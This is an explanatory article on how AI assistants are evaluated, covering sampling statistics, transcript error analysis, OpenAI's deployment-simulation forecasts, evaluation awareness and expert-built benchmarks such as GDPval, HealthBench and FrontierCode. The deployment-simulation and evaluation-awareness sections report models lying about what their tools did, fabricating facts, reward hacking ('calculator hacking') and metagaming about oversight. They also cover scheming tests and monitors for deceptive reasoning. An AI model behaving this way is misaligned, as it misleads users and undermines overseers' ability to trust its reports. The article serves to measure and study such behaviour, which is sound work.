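However, the weights can be wrong, and they go out of date. Writing fell from 36% of ChatGPT use to 24% between July 2024 and July 2025. If writing fell to 60% in the example and coding rose to 38%, the weighted score would drop to 82.2% even if the assistant hadn't changed. The team could update the score by recalculating it, without running new tests.

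Weights can also correct for uneven sampling in the source records. Chatterji and colleagues drew their sample from a table that OpenAI had already sampled at different rates over time, so they adjusted the weights to match the real number of messages. In its later Signals data, OpenAI made a similar adjustment for each day and found that it had little effect, with no weight above 1.5.

Weighting the groups doesn't correct an unrepresentative selection of cases within a group. If nearly all the coding cases are in Python, the 70% pass rate is weak evidence of how the model performs in other programming languages. The team should draw cases at random within each group, or divide the group further.

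### What a clean result can rule out

If the assistant gives no dangerous advice in any of the 100 medical cases, its true rate of dangerous advice could still be above zero. By the rule of three, if an event never happens in N random cases, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/N, which is 3% here.

The rule comes from asking how high the true rate could be before a clean result became surprising. If dangerous advice occurs at rate p, the chance of seeing none in N independent cases is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

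(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/N, or about 3/N. The approximation is good for 100 cases, where it gives 3% and the exact limit is 2.95%. For 10 cases it gives 30% and the exact limit is 26%, but 10 clean cases prove very little either way.

The number of test cases needed grows quickly as the tolerable failure rate falls. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 requests takes about 30,000 cases in which it never occurs. Failures this rare still matter for the most popular products. ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so a failure affecting one message in 10,000 would have happened about 260,000 times a day. One way to look for such failures before release is deployment simulation, in which a developer tests a new model on large numbers of real conversations.

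The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and that the grader would notice a dangerous answer. A hundred questions from the same three patients contain much less information than a hundred from different patients. The 3% limit applies only to requests like those in the sampling frame, so if the team excluded children's accounts, the limit doesn't cover the advice that children receive.

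### These cases or all similar cases?

The margins of error above assume that the team wants to generalise beyond its 500 cases, which isn't always the case. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on all the potential questions similar to those in the set.

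If a model gets the same result on each of 500 questions every time it runs, a single run establishes its benchmark accuracy with no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, because a different 500 questions might have been easier or harder.

Most models vary between attempts, which adds uncertainty to both measures. If a team makes K attempts at each of n randomly drawn questions, the variances (the squares of the standard errors) are

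benchmark accuracy: r / (nK)

generalized accuracy: b / n + r / (nK)

Here, r measures how much results vary between attempts at the same question, and b measures how much the model's chance of success varies between questions. More attempts reduce only the term containing K. To reduce b / n, the team needs more questions.

NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One is better on those questions, but the evidence may be too weak to say that it would be better on another set. The summary adds that many evaluators calculate uncertainty by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by √n, which is valid for generalized accuracy but overstates the uncertainty about performance on the fixed benchmark.

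Keller and colleagues also tested generalized linear mixed models, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. They applied it to 22 language models on three benchmarks. The method often gave narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy, though it relies on more assumptions. It also separated two sources of variation in the results. The language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid, but their results varied more from question to question on the table problems and more between attempts at the same question on the logic problems. New questions would therefore be especially useful for the table problems, and repeated attempts for the logic problems.

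"Similar" has a clear meaning only if the team can say what it sampled from, and the general benchmarks that Raji and colleagues criticised were weak on this point. The formula still produces a margin of error for 500 cases that three experts wrote from imagination, but it is hard to say what population the margin describes. Even for a random sample of last month's conversations, the margin doesn't account for people missing from the sampling frame or for requests that change next month.

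### Reading transcripts and grouping failures

The pass rate on a random sample shows how often an assistant succeeds or fails, but not what went wrong. To find that out, people read transcripts, the full records of what the user wrote and what the system did. Product teams call this error analysis, and they may do it before they have any formal evaluation. AI Engineer, a conference organiser, lists a 2026 workshop by Laurie Voss that puts reading and categorising failures before writing evaluations.

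Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evaluating AI products, recommend a method borrowed from qualitative research. A person who knows the product reads a varied sample of transcripts and writes a short note about each problem, without a prepared list of categories. At the shop, the notes might include "gave the normal return period for a sale item", "asked for the order number twice" and "promised a refund the policy doesn't allow". The reader then groups similar notes and counts them. The first and third notes might go under "misapplied the returns policy", and the second under "forgot earlier information". The reader keeps going through transcripts until no new kinds of failure appear.

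Waiting to define the categories helps because a team with a prepared list looks for problems it already expects. It doesn't remove judgement, since another reader might group "promised a refund the policy doesn't allow" with invented facts. The grouping affects what the team fixes. The team may need to write clearer instructions if the model misunderstood a policy, or add a check against the policy database if the model invented one.

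The rule of three can help a team decide when to stop reading transcripts. If the last 60 randomly chosen transcripts revealed no new kind of failure, then all the undiscovered kinds together probably affect no more than about 5% of conversations. This estimate is only a rough guide, because the team chose when to stop after seeing the results. It also doesn't rule out rare but severe failures, so the clinic from the earlier example should still look specifically for emergencies.

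Anthropic's guide to evaluating agents recommends reading a sample of transcripts every week, and the company has built its own tools for viewing them. Reading can reveal that an apparent failure was a good answer. In one flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, but the test marked it as a failure because its designers hadn't thought of that solution. According to the guide, reading also takes a lot of time, gives uneven coverage, and becomes less reliable as reviewers tire.

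### Why past failures can't give a failure rate

Error analysis, bug reports and complaints all produce good test cases. Anthropic advises teams to start with the failures that affect users most. But a set built this way doesn't record how many similar conversations went well, so teams can't use it to tell how common failures are.

User feedback can't reliably show which failures are most common either. Suppose the assistant mishandles 40 refunds in a month and gives wrong product details 400 times. Customers report half of the refund problems, because they want their money, but only 2% of the wrong details, because few people notice them. The team receives 20 reports about refunds and 8 about product details, so refund failures seem more than twice as common, although they happen a tenth as often. Anthropic likewise warns that user feedback leans towards severe problems.

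Chance can also make a useless fix look successful. Imagine an assistant that fails at random on 10% of attempts at any question. The team collects 50 failures, changes the instructions and runs the cases again. About 45 will pass even if the change did nothing, because each case entered the set through one unlucky attempt. To find out whether the fix worked, the team should rerun the old version several times on the same cases and compare its results with the new version's. Similarly, if all the cases are failures of model A, an equally good model B will tend to look better.

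A failure-based set is still important for catching old problems that return. Anthropic calls this a regression evaluation and says its pass rate should be close to 100%, so that any drop is a warning. To estimate how often failures occur in real use, the team also needs a random sample.

The shop can combine flagged and randomly sampled conversations if it knows each conversation's chance of selection. Suppose that users flag 200 of its 10,000 monthly conversations, and staff read all 200 and find 120 failures. Staff also read a random one in 50 of the 9,800 unflagged conversations, 196 in total, and find 6 failures. Each of those 6 represents about 50 conversations, so the unflagged group probably contains about 300 failures. The estimated total is 420, a failure rate of 4.2%, whereas the flagged conversations alone would have suggested 60%. Because the random sample contained only 6 failures,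 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 7%. Reading more of the unflagged conversations would narrow that range.

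## Do samples of real conversations predict how a model behaves after release?

A random sample of last month's conversations shows how often the current assistant fails, but a team planning to replace it wants to know how often the new one will fail before any customer has used it. To estimate this, OpenAI gives old conversations to the new model and grades its replies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call this method deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, and they compared its forecasts with what ChatGPT's models did after release.

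### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Software picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
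4. The team adds any important new kinds to its list and fixes the instructions that a grader model will follow for each kind. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecasts.

Suppose a customer asked the shop's old assistant where her parcel was, and then complained about its answer. The simulation keeps her question, deletes the rest and has the new assistant answer. It stops after one reply because her complaint was about the old assistant's answer, which the new one may not give. The method therefore can't show how a long conversation with the new assistant would develop. In early experiments, however, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

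The last step makes the method unusually easy to check, because a forecast of 20 bad replies per 100,000 can be compared with the actual rate after release. A benchmark score of 80% can't be checked this way because it doesn't correspond to a specific prediction.

### Which conversations, and which behaviours

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or inventing search results.

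The sample left out temporary chats, business accounts, OpenAI's own staff, and people who hadn't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It also left out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other companies' products that run on OpenAI's models. For technical reasons, it excluded every conversation with an attached file. The forecasts therefore don't cover cases such as a lawyer uploading a contract and asking for a summary, where a model that invents facts could do serious damage.

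For GPT-5.4, the team preregistered its forecasts, which means that it filed them before seeing the results. It had three hypotheses:

- Simulation would beat the assumption that each rate stays the same as for the previous model.
- Simulation would beat forecasts from OpenAI's existing tests.
- No new kind of misalignment would affect more than about 0.003% of replies.

The team filed its first forecasts in early March 2026. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team later corrected two errors in its comparisons, both of which had favoured simulation. It made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 entirely in retrospect.

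### Simulation against difficult prompts

The existing tests use "challenging prompts", which are real conversations in which earlier models behaved badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company's safety document for the model, warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent average use. GPT-5.4 gave unacceptable replies to 21% of the challenging prompts about harassment, but graders flagged harassment in only about 0.06% of its replies to real users.

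Williams and colleagues tested whether difficult prompts could still show if a problem was getting better or worse. Across three releases, they found 13 cases in which the real rate of disallowed content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts predicted 7.

Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, which counted as a miss. Without extremism, simulation has a smaller lead, with 9 correct predictions out of 10 against 7 out of 10 for the challenging prompts. When the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, neither method did much better than a coin toss (8 out of 14 for simulation and 9 out of 14 for the challenging prompts).

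Simulation has a clearer advantage in estimating how common a behaviour will be, since challenging prompts weren't designed for that. To get a forecast from those prompts, Williams and colleagues had to fit a line for each category, relating test scores to real rates for only three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts on non-violent crime, so the forecast from the line was 0.7 bad replies per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and the forecast from simulation was 12.0. Simulation gave the better estimate in six of nine categories. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), but they don't count this as confirming their hypothesis, because they had corrected the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

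### Simulation against assuming no change

The simplest forecast is that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. On average, simulation didn't beat it. To compare the two, the team scored each forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were right:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

Here, N is the number of real replies, K is the number the grader flagged, and p is the forecast rate. Lower scores are better. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, so the results did not support the first hypothesis (p-value = 0.66).

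The results varied a lot by category. The table shows some of the best and worst, in flagged replies per 100,000. The last column is the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× |
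| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |

The first row shows why the method could be valuable. GPT-5.4 misreported what its tools had done about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted this increase almost exactly. But it predicted that fabricated facts and calculator hacking would become much less common, and both became more common.

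OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. It also emphasises the categories that changed most, since those matter most for a release. Simulation beat the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Focusing on the 11 favours simulation, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change, and selecting those categories afterwards guarantees that the no-change forecast was wrong by at least a factor of 1.5. A team would probably do best to investigate when simulation predicts a large change, and not to take a predicted fall as reassurance.

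The third hypothesis held up, in that an audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misalignment. However, the 0.003% limit depends on the audit noticing any behaviour that occurred at least ten times. (The rule of three gives a limit of about 0.0004%, but only if the audit never misses a case.) The main evidence that the audit works is that it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared, but that is one success with a fairly common behaviour.

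### Outdated conversations or an unrealistic test?

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser tool to do a calculation but behaves as if it had searched for information. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn credit in training without doing what its developers wanted. A user might not notice, because the calculation could still be correct.

The forecast for this behaviour was 21 times too low, and there are two possible reasons. The old conversations may have differed from the ones that people had with GPT-5.4, or the simulation may have differed from the real product. To separate them, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on its own conversations from after the release. The error then splits into two factors:

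actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / rerun rate) × (rerun rate / forecast)

In the first factor, the model and the conversations are the same, so any difference must come from the test environment. In the second, only the conversations differ. If one factor is above 1 and the other is below it, the errors partly cancel out, and a forecast can seem more reliable than it is.

Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the simulated replies through different software from the real product's, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because fixing software is easier than predicting what users will ask.

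Old conversations still cause some error. For a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from OpenAI changing the model's standing instructions rather than from changes in what users wanted. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods, which helps cover seasonal patterns such as school terms, but they now think the most recent conversations might have worked better.

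The environment is hardest to reproduce for agents, which carry out long tasks using tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of changes to files and requests to other systems, and the files it used may no longer exist a month later. Running an untested model on the live systems would risk causing the harm that the test is meant to predict.

For this reason, Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. They gave the imitating model the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. A grader model then tried to tell real records from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated record for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, about what random guessing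 would give. However, GPT-5.4 both imitated the tools and judged the results, so it may have overlooked flaws in its own simulations that a person would have spotted.

### Evaluation awareness

Another possible advantage of real conversations is that they don't look like tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because it has noticed the test, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

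*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates two ways of measuring this. Researchers can ask a model whether a record comes from a test, which measures its ability to tell. Or they can look for places where a model mentions unprompted that it might be in a test, which is better evidence that the idea might have affected its behaviour.

Williams and colleagues did both with GPT-5.2. They also looked for metagaming, a broader category that OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) defines as reasoning about grading or oversight outside the situation the task describes. A model is metagaming if it follows an instruction only because "they may monitor" it, even if it doesn't think it is in a test.

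| Measure | Real conversations | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model says it is a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of the model's alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in capability tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The traditional tests included public and private datasets, and GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all of them. Its reasoning suggested it mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". When it mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

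A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily think about being tested when it isn't asked. The figure of 26.8% combines 15 datasets that test for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of goals that the developers didn't intend. In eight of them, GPT-5.2's reasoning never mentioned a test of its alignment. Nearly all the mentions came from one large dataset, where the rate was 44%. The task in that dataset was about sabotaging a safety evaluation, which a model could hardly consider without thinking about evaluations.

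The AISI case study makes a related distinction between awareness that comes from the task and awareness that comes from the environment. If real users set the same suspicious-looking task, the model would be just as suspicious of them, so the test result could still be a fair guide. An unrealistic environment is a bigger problem because it makes the model suspicious only during the test. Some dangerous tasks have no real counterpart yet, so no sample of conversations can supply a natural version of them.

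These results are good evidence that simulated conversations look real, but in this experiment GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had taken part in. A new model might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. Even a simulation that looks real may not give an accurate forecast, because differences between the simulation and the product can change how a model behaves even if the model doesn't detect them.

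### WildChat as a substitute for private data

Researchers outside OpenAI can't sample ChatGPT's conversations. The best-known public alternative is WildChat, on which Anthropic's outside research groups tested their questions. To build it, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to chatbots running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree twice to the collection and publication of their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. They used software to remove names, phone numbers and other personal details.

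People who accept such an offer may not be typical users. About 22% of WildChat's conversations came from the United States, 16% from Russia and 10% from China. In a sample of 1,000, about 62% of requests were for help with writing, including fiction, and 7% were for code. Chatterji and colleagues found a far smaller share of writing requests in ChatGPT, although the two studies defined the category differently. Automated tools flagged about 10% of WildChat users' messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content.

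WildChat conversations proved useful for predicting how ChatGPT misbehaves in real use. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, took a random sample of roughly 100,000 of them and had five OpenAI models rewrite the final reply in each. They then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies with the rates in real use. For the three most recent models, the estimates were wrong by a factor of less than three on average, and 95% of all the estimates were within a factor of about 11. The sample could also expose faults that nobody had seen when WildChat's users were writing. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, for example, appeared at a similar rate to the one in real use.

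Williams and colleagues predicted models' behaviour after release more accurately with OpenAI's recent private conversations than with the public dataset WildChat. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's data and 2.44 with WildChat. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat is therefore too unreliable to settle a close choice between two models, but an outside auditor could use it to learn which problems are common and which are rare.

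WildChat did worst on six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agents, including lying about tools and claiming to work in the background. They report errors about 37 times larger there than in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so they may have calculated the two figures differently. Even if the factor of 37 is doubtful, larger errors in these categories make sense because the sampled conversations contain little of the long, tool-based work in which agents go wrong. About two-thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. The "real" rates also came from ChatGPT and not from Codex, where agents do much more.

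Outside researchers face a further obstacle because OpenAI doesn't publish its models' full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. The error increased most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. This is expected, since a model's hidden doubts are hard to detect without its reasoning. A ranking of different companies' models on WildChat also closely matched one from Petri, a tool that generates its own test conversations.

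The original WildChat data is getting old. A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, includes conversations up to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily traffic towards the end that didn't look like ordinary conversation, so it analysed only data from before September 2024. Neither version is a good sampling frame for a researcher who wants to know how people use agents in late 2026.

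### What people still decided

Deployment simulation removes the large job of writing or choosing prompts, but people still chose what to look for. The 20 categories came from OpenAI's earlier research and safety reports, and they vary enormously in importance. In GPT-5.4's real conversations, the grader flagged needless requests for confirmation in 17.6 replies per 100,000 and disallowed sexual content involving minors in 12.3. The statistical tests gave no extra weight to the second, so anyone reading the results has to account for its greater importance.

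People also approved the grading instructions, which define each behaviour. For example, the grader for "fabricated facts" looks for statements that the model presents as true although its reasoning indicates that they aren't. An honest mistake doesn't count, even though it might mislead the user just as badly.

It is unclear how well the graders apply these instructions. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, but neither their paper nor its appendices report how often the graders agree with people. AEI, an American think tank, gives second-hand figures for a related tool, OpenAI's monitor for deceptive reasoning in GPT-5. It says the monitor was right about 81% of the replies it flagged and caught 84% of the deceptive ones, but doesn't explain who or what determined which replies were deceptive.

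When a behaviour is rare, small grading mistakes can greatly distort estimates of how often it occurs. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches 84% of these, or about 8. If the grader also wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless replies, that adds about 10 false alarms, which make up more than half of the flagged replies. Checking the forecast after release wouldn't reveal this, because the same grader labels both the simulated and the real replies, so a forecast can predict the grader's labels perfectly and still be wrong about how often the model misbehaves.

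People have to read flagged replies to find such mistakes. In its work on metagaming, OpenAI had staff manually confirm the cases that software had flagged in ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI also investigated why GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on challenging prompts about hate, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.5 system card attributes the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow.

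Someone also has to decide what rate of policy violations is acceptable. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI estimated that about 47 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy if no other safeguard stopped them. According to the system card, OpenAI would have investigated a larger deterioration in the most safety-relevant categories, but the card doesn't give a rate at which the company would have delayed the release.

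## When do experts need to write the test cases?

Random sampling and deployment simulation both depend on conversations that have already happened. The clinic has none before it launches its medical assistant, so the first test cases have to come from people who can predict what patients will ask. Waiting for records wouldn't help much with rare emergencies either. A year of messages might include none about a child who has swallowed a button battery, but a doctor could write that case in a few minutes.

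Usage records also contain little about work that people don't yet give to models. If accountants assume that a chatbot can't prepare a company's accounts, they won't ask it to, and their conversations can't show whether they're right. In other fields the material exists but is private. A law firm can't hand over its clients' contracts, and removing the names, dates and sums may also remove the original problem, so a lawyer has to invent a similar contract. Open software projects have thousands of solved bugs that are public, but models may have seen the solutions in training.

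Some teams combine records of real use with expert writing. *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025) describes POLLUX, a Russian-language benchmark built this way. The team grouped the Russian requests in WildChat into 35 types of task. Panels of specialists then divided these further, adding literary and scientific genres that they thought the set should cover, and wrote 2,100 new prompts.

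### GDPval and the choice of occupations

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to measure how well models do paid professional work, including kinds for which few people use them. The researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and in each sector picked about five occupations that pay the most in total wages and consist mainly of computer work. To identify computer work, they had GPT-4o label every task listed for an occupation in O\*NET, a US government database of jobs. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting each task by frequency, importance and relevance. OpenAI calls the 60% threshold a starting point. Workers in the 44 selected occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

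Experts wrote the tasks at the next stage. Each had at least four years' experience in the occupation, and the average was 14. They had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. They based each task on their own past work, writing a request and supplying the finished product that a professional would deliver. About two-thirds of the requests had files attached. A language model flagged possible problems, such as a task that looked like five minutes' work, but the experts could ignore its advice. At least three people then reviewed each task. One checked that it met the project's rules, another from the same occupation checked that it was representative and possible to complete, and a third worked with the task's writer on revisions. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, of which OpenAI has published 220.

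GDPval judges models against a professional's finished work, which a chat log could not have supplied, although it could have supplied some of the requests. Graders from the same occupation see the request, the files and unlabelled pieces of work, and rank the work. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested in the original 2025 study, matched or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons. The grading wasn't perfectly blind, since Grok's work sometimes included its name. Two graders agreed on the same work about 71% of the time, so a small lead may not show that one model is better than another.

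GDPval leaves out physical work, tasks that need proprietary software or personal data, and anything that involves talking to other people. Even within the chosen occupations, the published subset covers only 208 of the 1,470 tasks O\*NET lists for them, or 14%. It has just five tasks per occupation, so its results for nurses or lawyers, for example, are weak evidence about those professions.

In *GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and Patel argue that selecting tasks by GDP share or O\*NET occupation is a mistake, because the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few sectors. Their benchmark covers fields such as chip design and quantitative trading and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. Wages measure what employers pay for now, while GDPx relies on a forecast of what they will pay AI companies for. Having experts write more tasks wouldn't settle which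 definition of "valuable" to use.

Artificial Analysis runs GDPval's public tasks with automatic grading, in a version called GDPval-AA. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, it does this because expert grading is too slow and costly for continuous comparisons. OpenAI has since followed GDPval with *LifeVal*, which covers unpaid everyday tasks such as finding childcare and dealing with government paperwork.

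### HealthBench and the doctors' criteria

OpenAI developed HealthBench with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical models. The benchmark contains 5,000 health conversations, which TechRound reports are in 49 languages. OpenAI produced the conversations through synthetic generation and adversarial testing rather than taking them from clinic records, so the physicians' most distinctive contribution was the scoring.

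Each conversation ends with a user's message, and the model under test has to reply. Physicians wrote a rubric for that particular conversation, with each criterion worth up to ten points or carrying a penalty. There are 48,562 criteria in all, or about ten per conversation. A grader model based on GPT-4.1 decides which ones the reply meets, and the score is

score = points earned / maximum possible points

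Suppose a parent writes that a child has swallowed a button battery. A doctor might give ten points for telling the parent to go to an emergency department immediately, four for asking when it happened, and minus six for suggesting that the child vomit. A reply that gives the right instruction but doesn't ask when it happened would score 10/14, or 71%. If it also recommended vomiting, it would score 4/14, or 29%.

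A log could contain the parent's question, but it wouldn't show that vomiting is dangerous here or how heavily to penalise a model for missing that. Doctors also helped decide which situations deserved attention. HealthBench has seven themes, including emergencies, global health and handling uncertainty, so it can cover emergencies far more thoroughly than a sample of 10,000 messages with only 20 about emergencies. The medical survey reports that models' average scores doubled within a year, but worst-case performance was still about a third lower and behaviour in emergencies remained unreliable.

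The same selection makes HealthBench a poor guide to how often a medical assistant fails in everyday use. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI chose the conversations partly for difficulty. The invented patients may also be too helpful, because someone who knows the diagnosis tends to mention the symptom that matters. A real patient may leave it out, mention it only in passing, or give the wrong name for a medicine.

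*HealthBench Professional*, a later version, is closer to one kind of real use. Physicians wrote its conversations with ChatGPT for Clinicians, covering care consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases. OpenAI released the benchmark alongside the product, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 beat doctors who had unlimited time and internet access. Because this version tests how models serve clinicians, who can describe a case precisely, it doesn't fill the gap left by HealthBench's invented patients. OpenAI also selected cases that were difficult for its own current models, which could make another company's models look better by comparison.

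### FrontierCode and what a maintainer would accept

In open-source software, anyone can propose a change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it. These decisions are public, so a benchmark builder could collect thousands of them without hiring anyone. But the record usually shows one accepted solution, not every other solution the maintainers would have accepted or refused.

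Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, hired maintainers to build the tasks for its benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, for which more than 20 developers from 36 projects built 150 tasks. For each task, the maintainer listed criteria and marked some as "blockers", meaning that failing one was serious enough to refuse a change. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on the weights of all the criteria it meets, including minor ones such as readable code.

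One task was to write a helper function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the function but used it only for the first line of multi-line warnings, and printed the remaining lines directly. A user would see the same text. The maintainer still made this a blocker, because a later change to the function could send the first line to one place and the rest to another. That is a reasonable view of good code, but a start-up in a hurry might have merged the change.

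Maintainers then had to test their own criteria. They tried to pass with a bad solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, and wrote a valid but unusual solution to make sure it wasn't rejected. They also wrote four solutions of different quality to see whether the scores separated them. An experienced colleague and a Cognition researcher reviewed every task, and researchers solved some of the tasks to check that the instructions were clear.

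Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) draws on 55% more projects than the first version and has 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a good programmer would infer without being told. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in another, the model has to fix both. The new version separates models more clearly. Cognition ran eight models on both it and its predecessor, version 1.1, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores was 11 percentage points on version 1.1 and 28 on version 2.0, where Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%.

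In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition's reviews often found subtle errors in the original changes, and in one case an AI agent discovered a security hole in code a project was already using. Treating past merges as correct would have copied such errors into the dataset's scoring.

FrontierCode reflects the standards of well-run public projects, whose maintainers know their code well. It leaves out companies' private code, small one-off scripts, and requests from people who can't program and don't know what to ask for. When Cognition launched the benchmark, it said it had no plans to publish the tasks, to avoid contamination. Keeping the tasks private protects the scores but prevents outsiders from checking whether a particular blocker is fair.

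### What expert work costs

Few teams publish their full costs. The figures below cover different kinds of work, from checking old questions to building a software task from scratch.

| Dataset | What people did | Published pay or time | Rough figure per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMEval-Fair | 38 experts checked and cleaned exam questions, leaving 78,009 | $48,700 in total | $0.62 |
| POLLUX | Expert panels wrote 2,100 prompts | $10.73 an hour, 2 to 2.5 hours per prompt | $21 to $27 |
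| GDPval | Professionals wrote 1,320 tasks | 8.6 hours on average to do a task's work | $391 at median US wages |
| FrontierCode (first version) | Maintainers built 150 tasks | More than 40 hours per task | At least $4,000, assuming $100 an hour |

The first two totals are similar, since writing POLLUX's prompts must have cost about $45,000 to $56,000. For roughly the same money, *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) got 37 times as many questions because it took them from Chinese university exams instead of having people write them. The people it calls experts seem to have been mostly graduate students. Software then turned the 78,009 original questions into more than 220,000 variants. The project spent a further $10,000 on people to grade answers by hand. Reusing exam questions was a cheap way to test academic knowledge, but cleaning them could not turn them into everyday requests,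 such as for help with a tax return.

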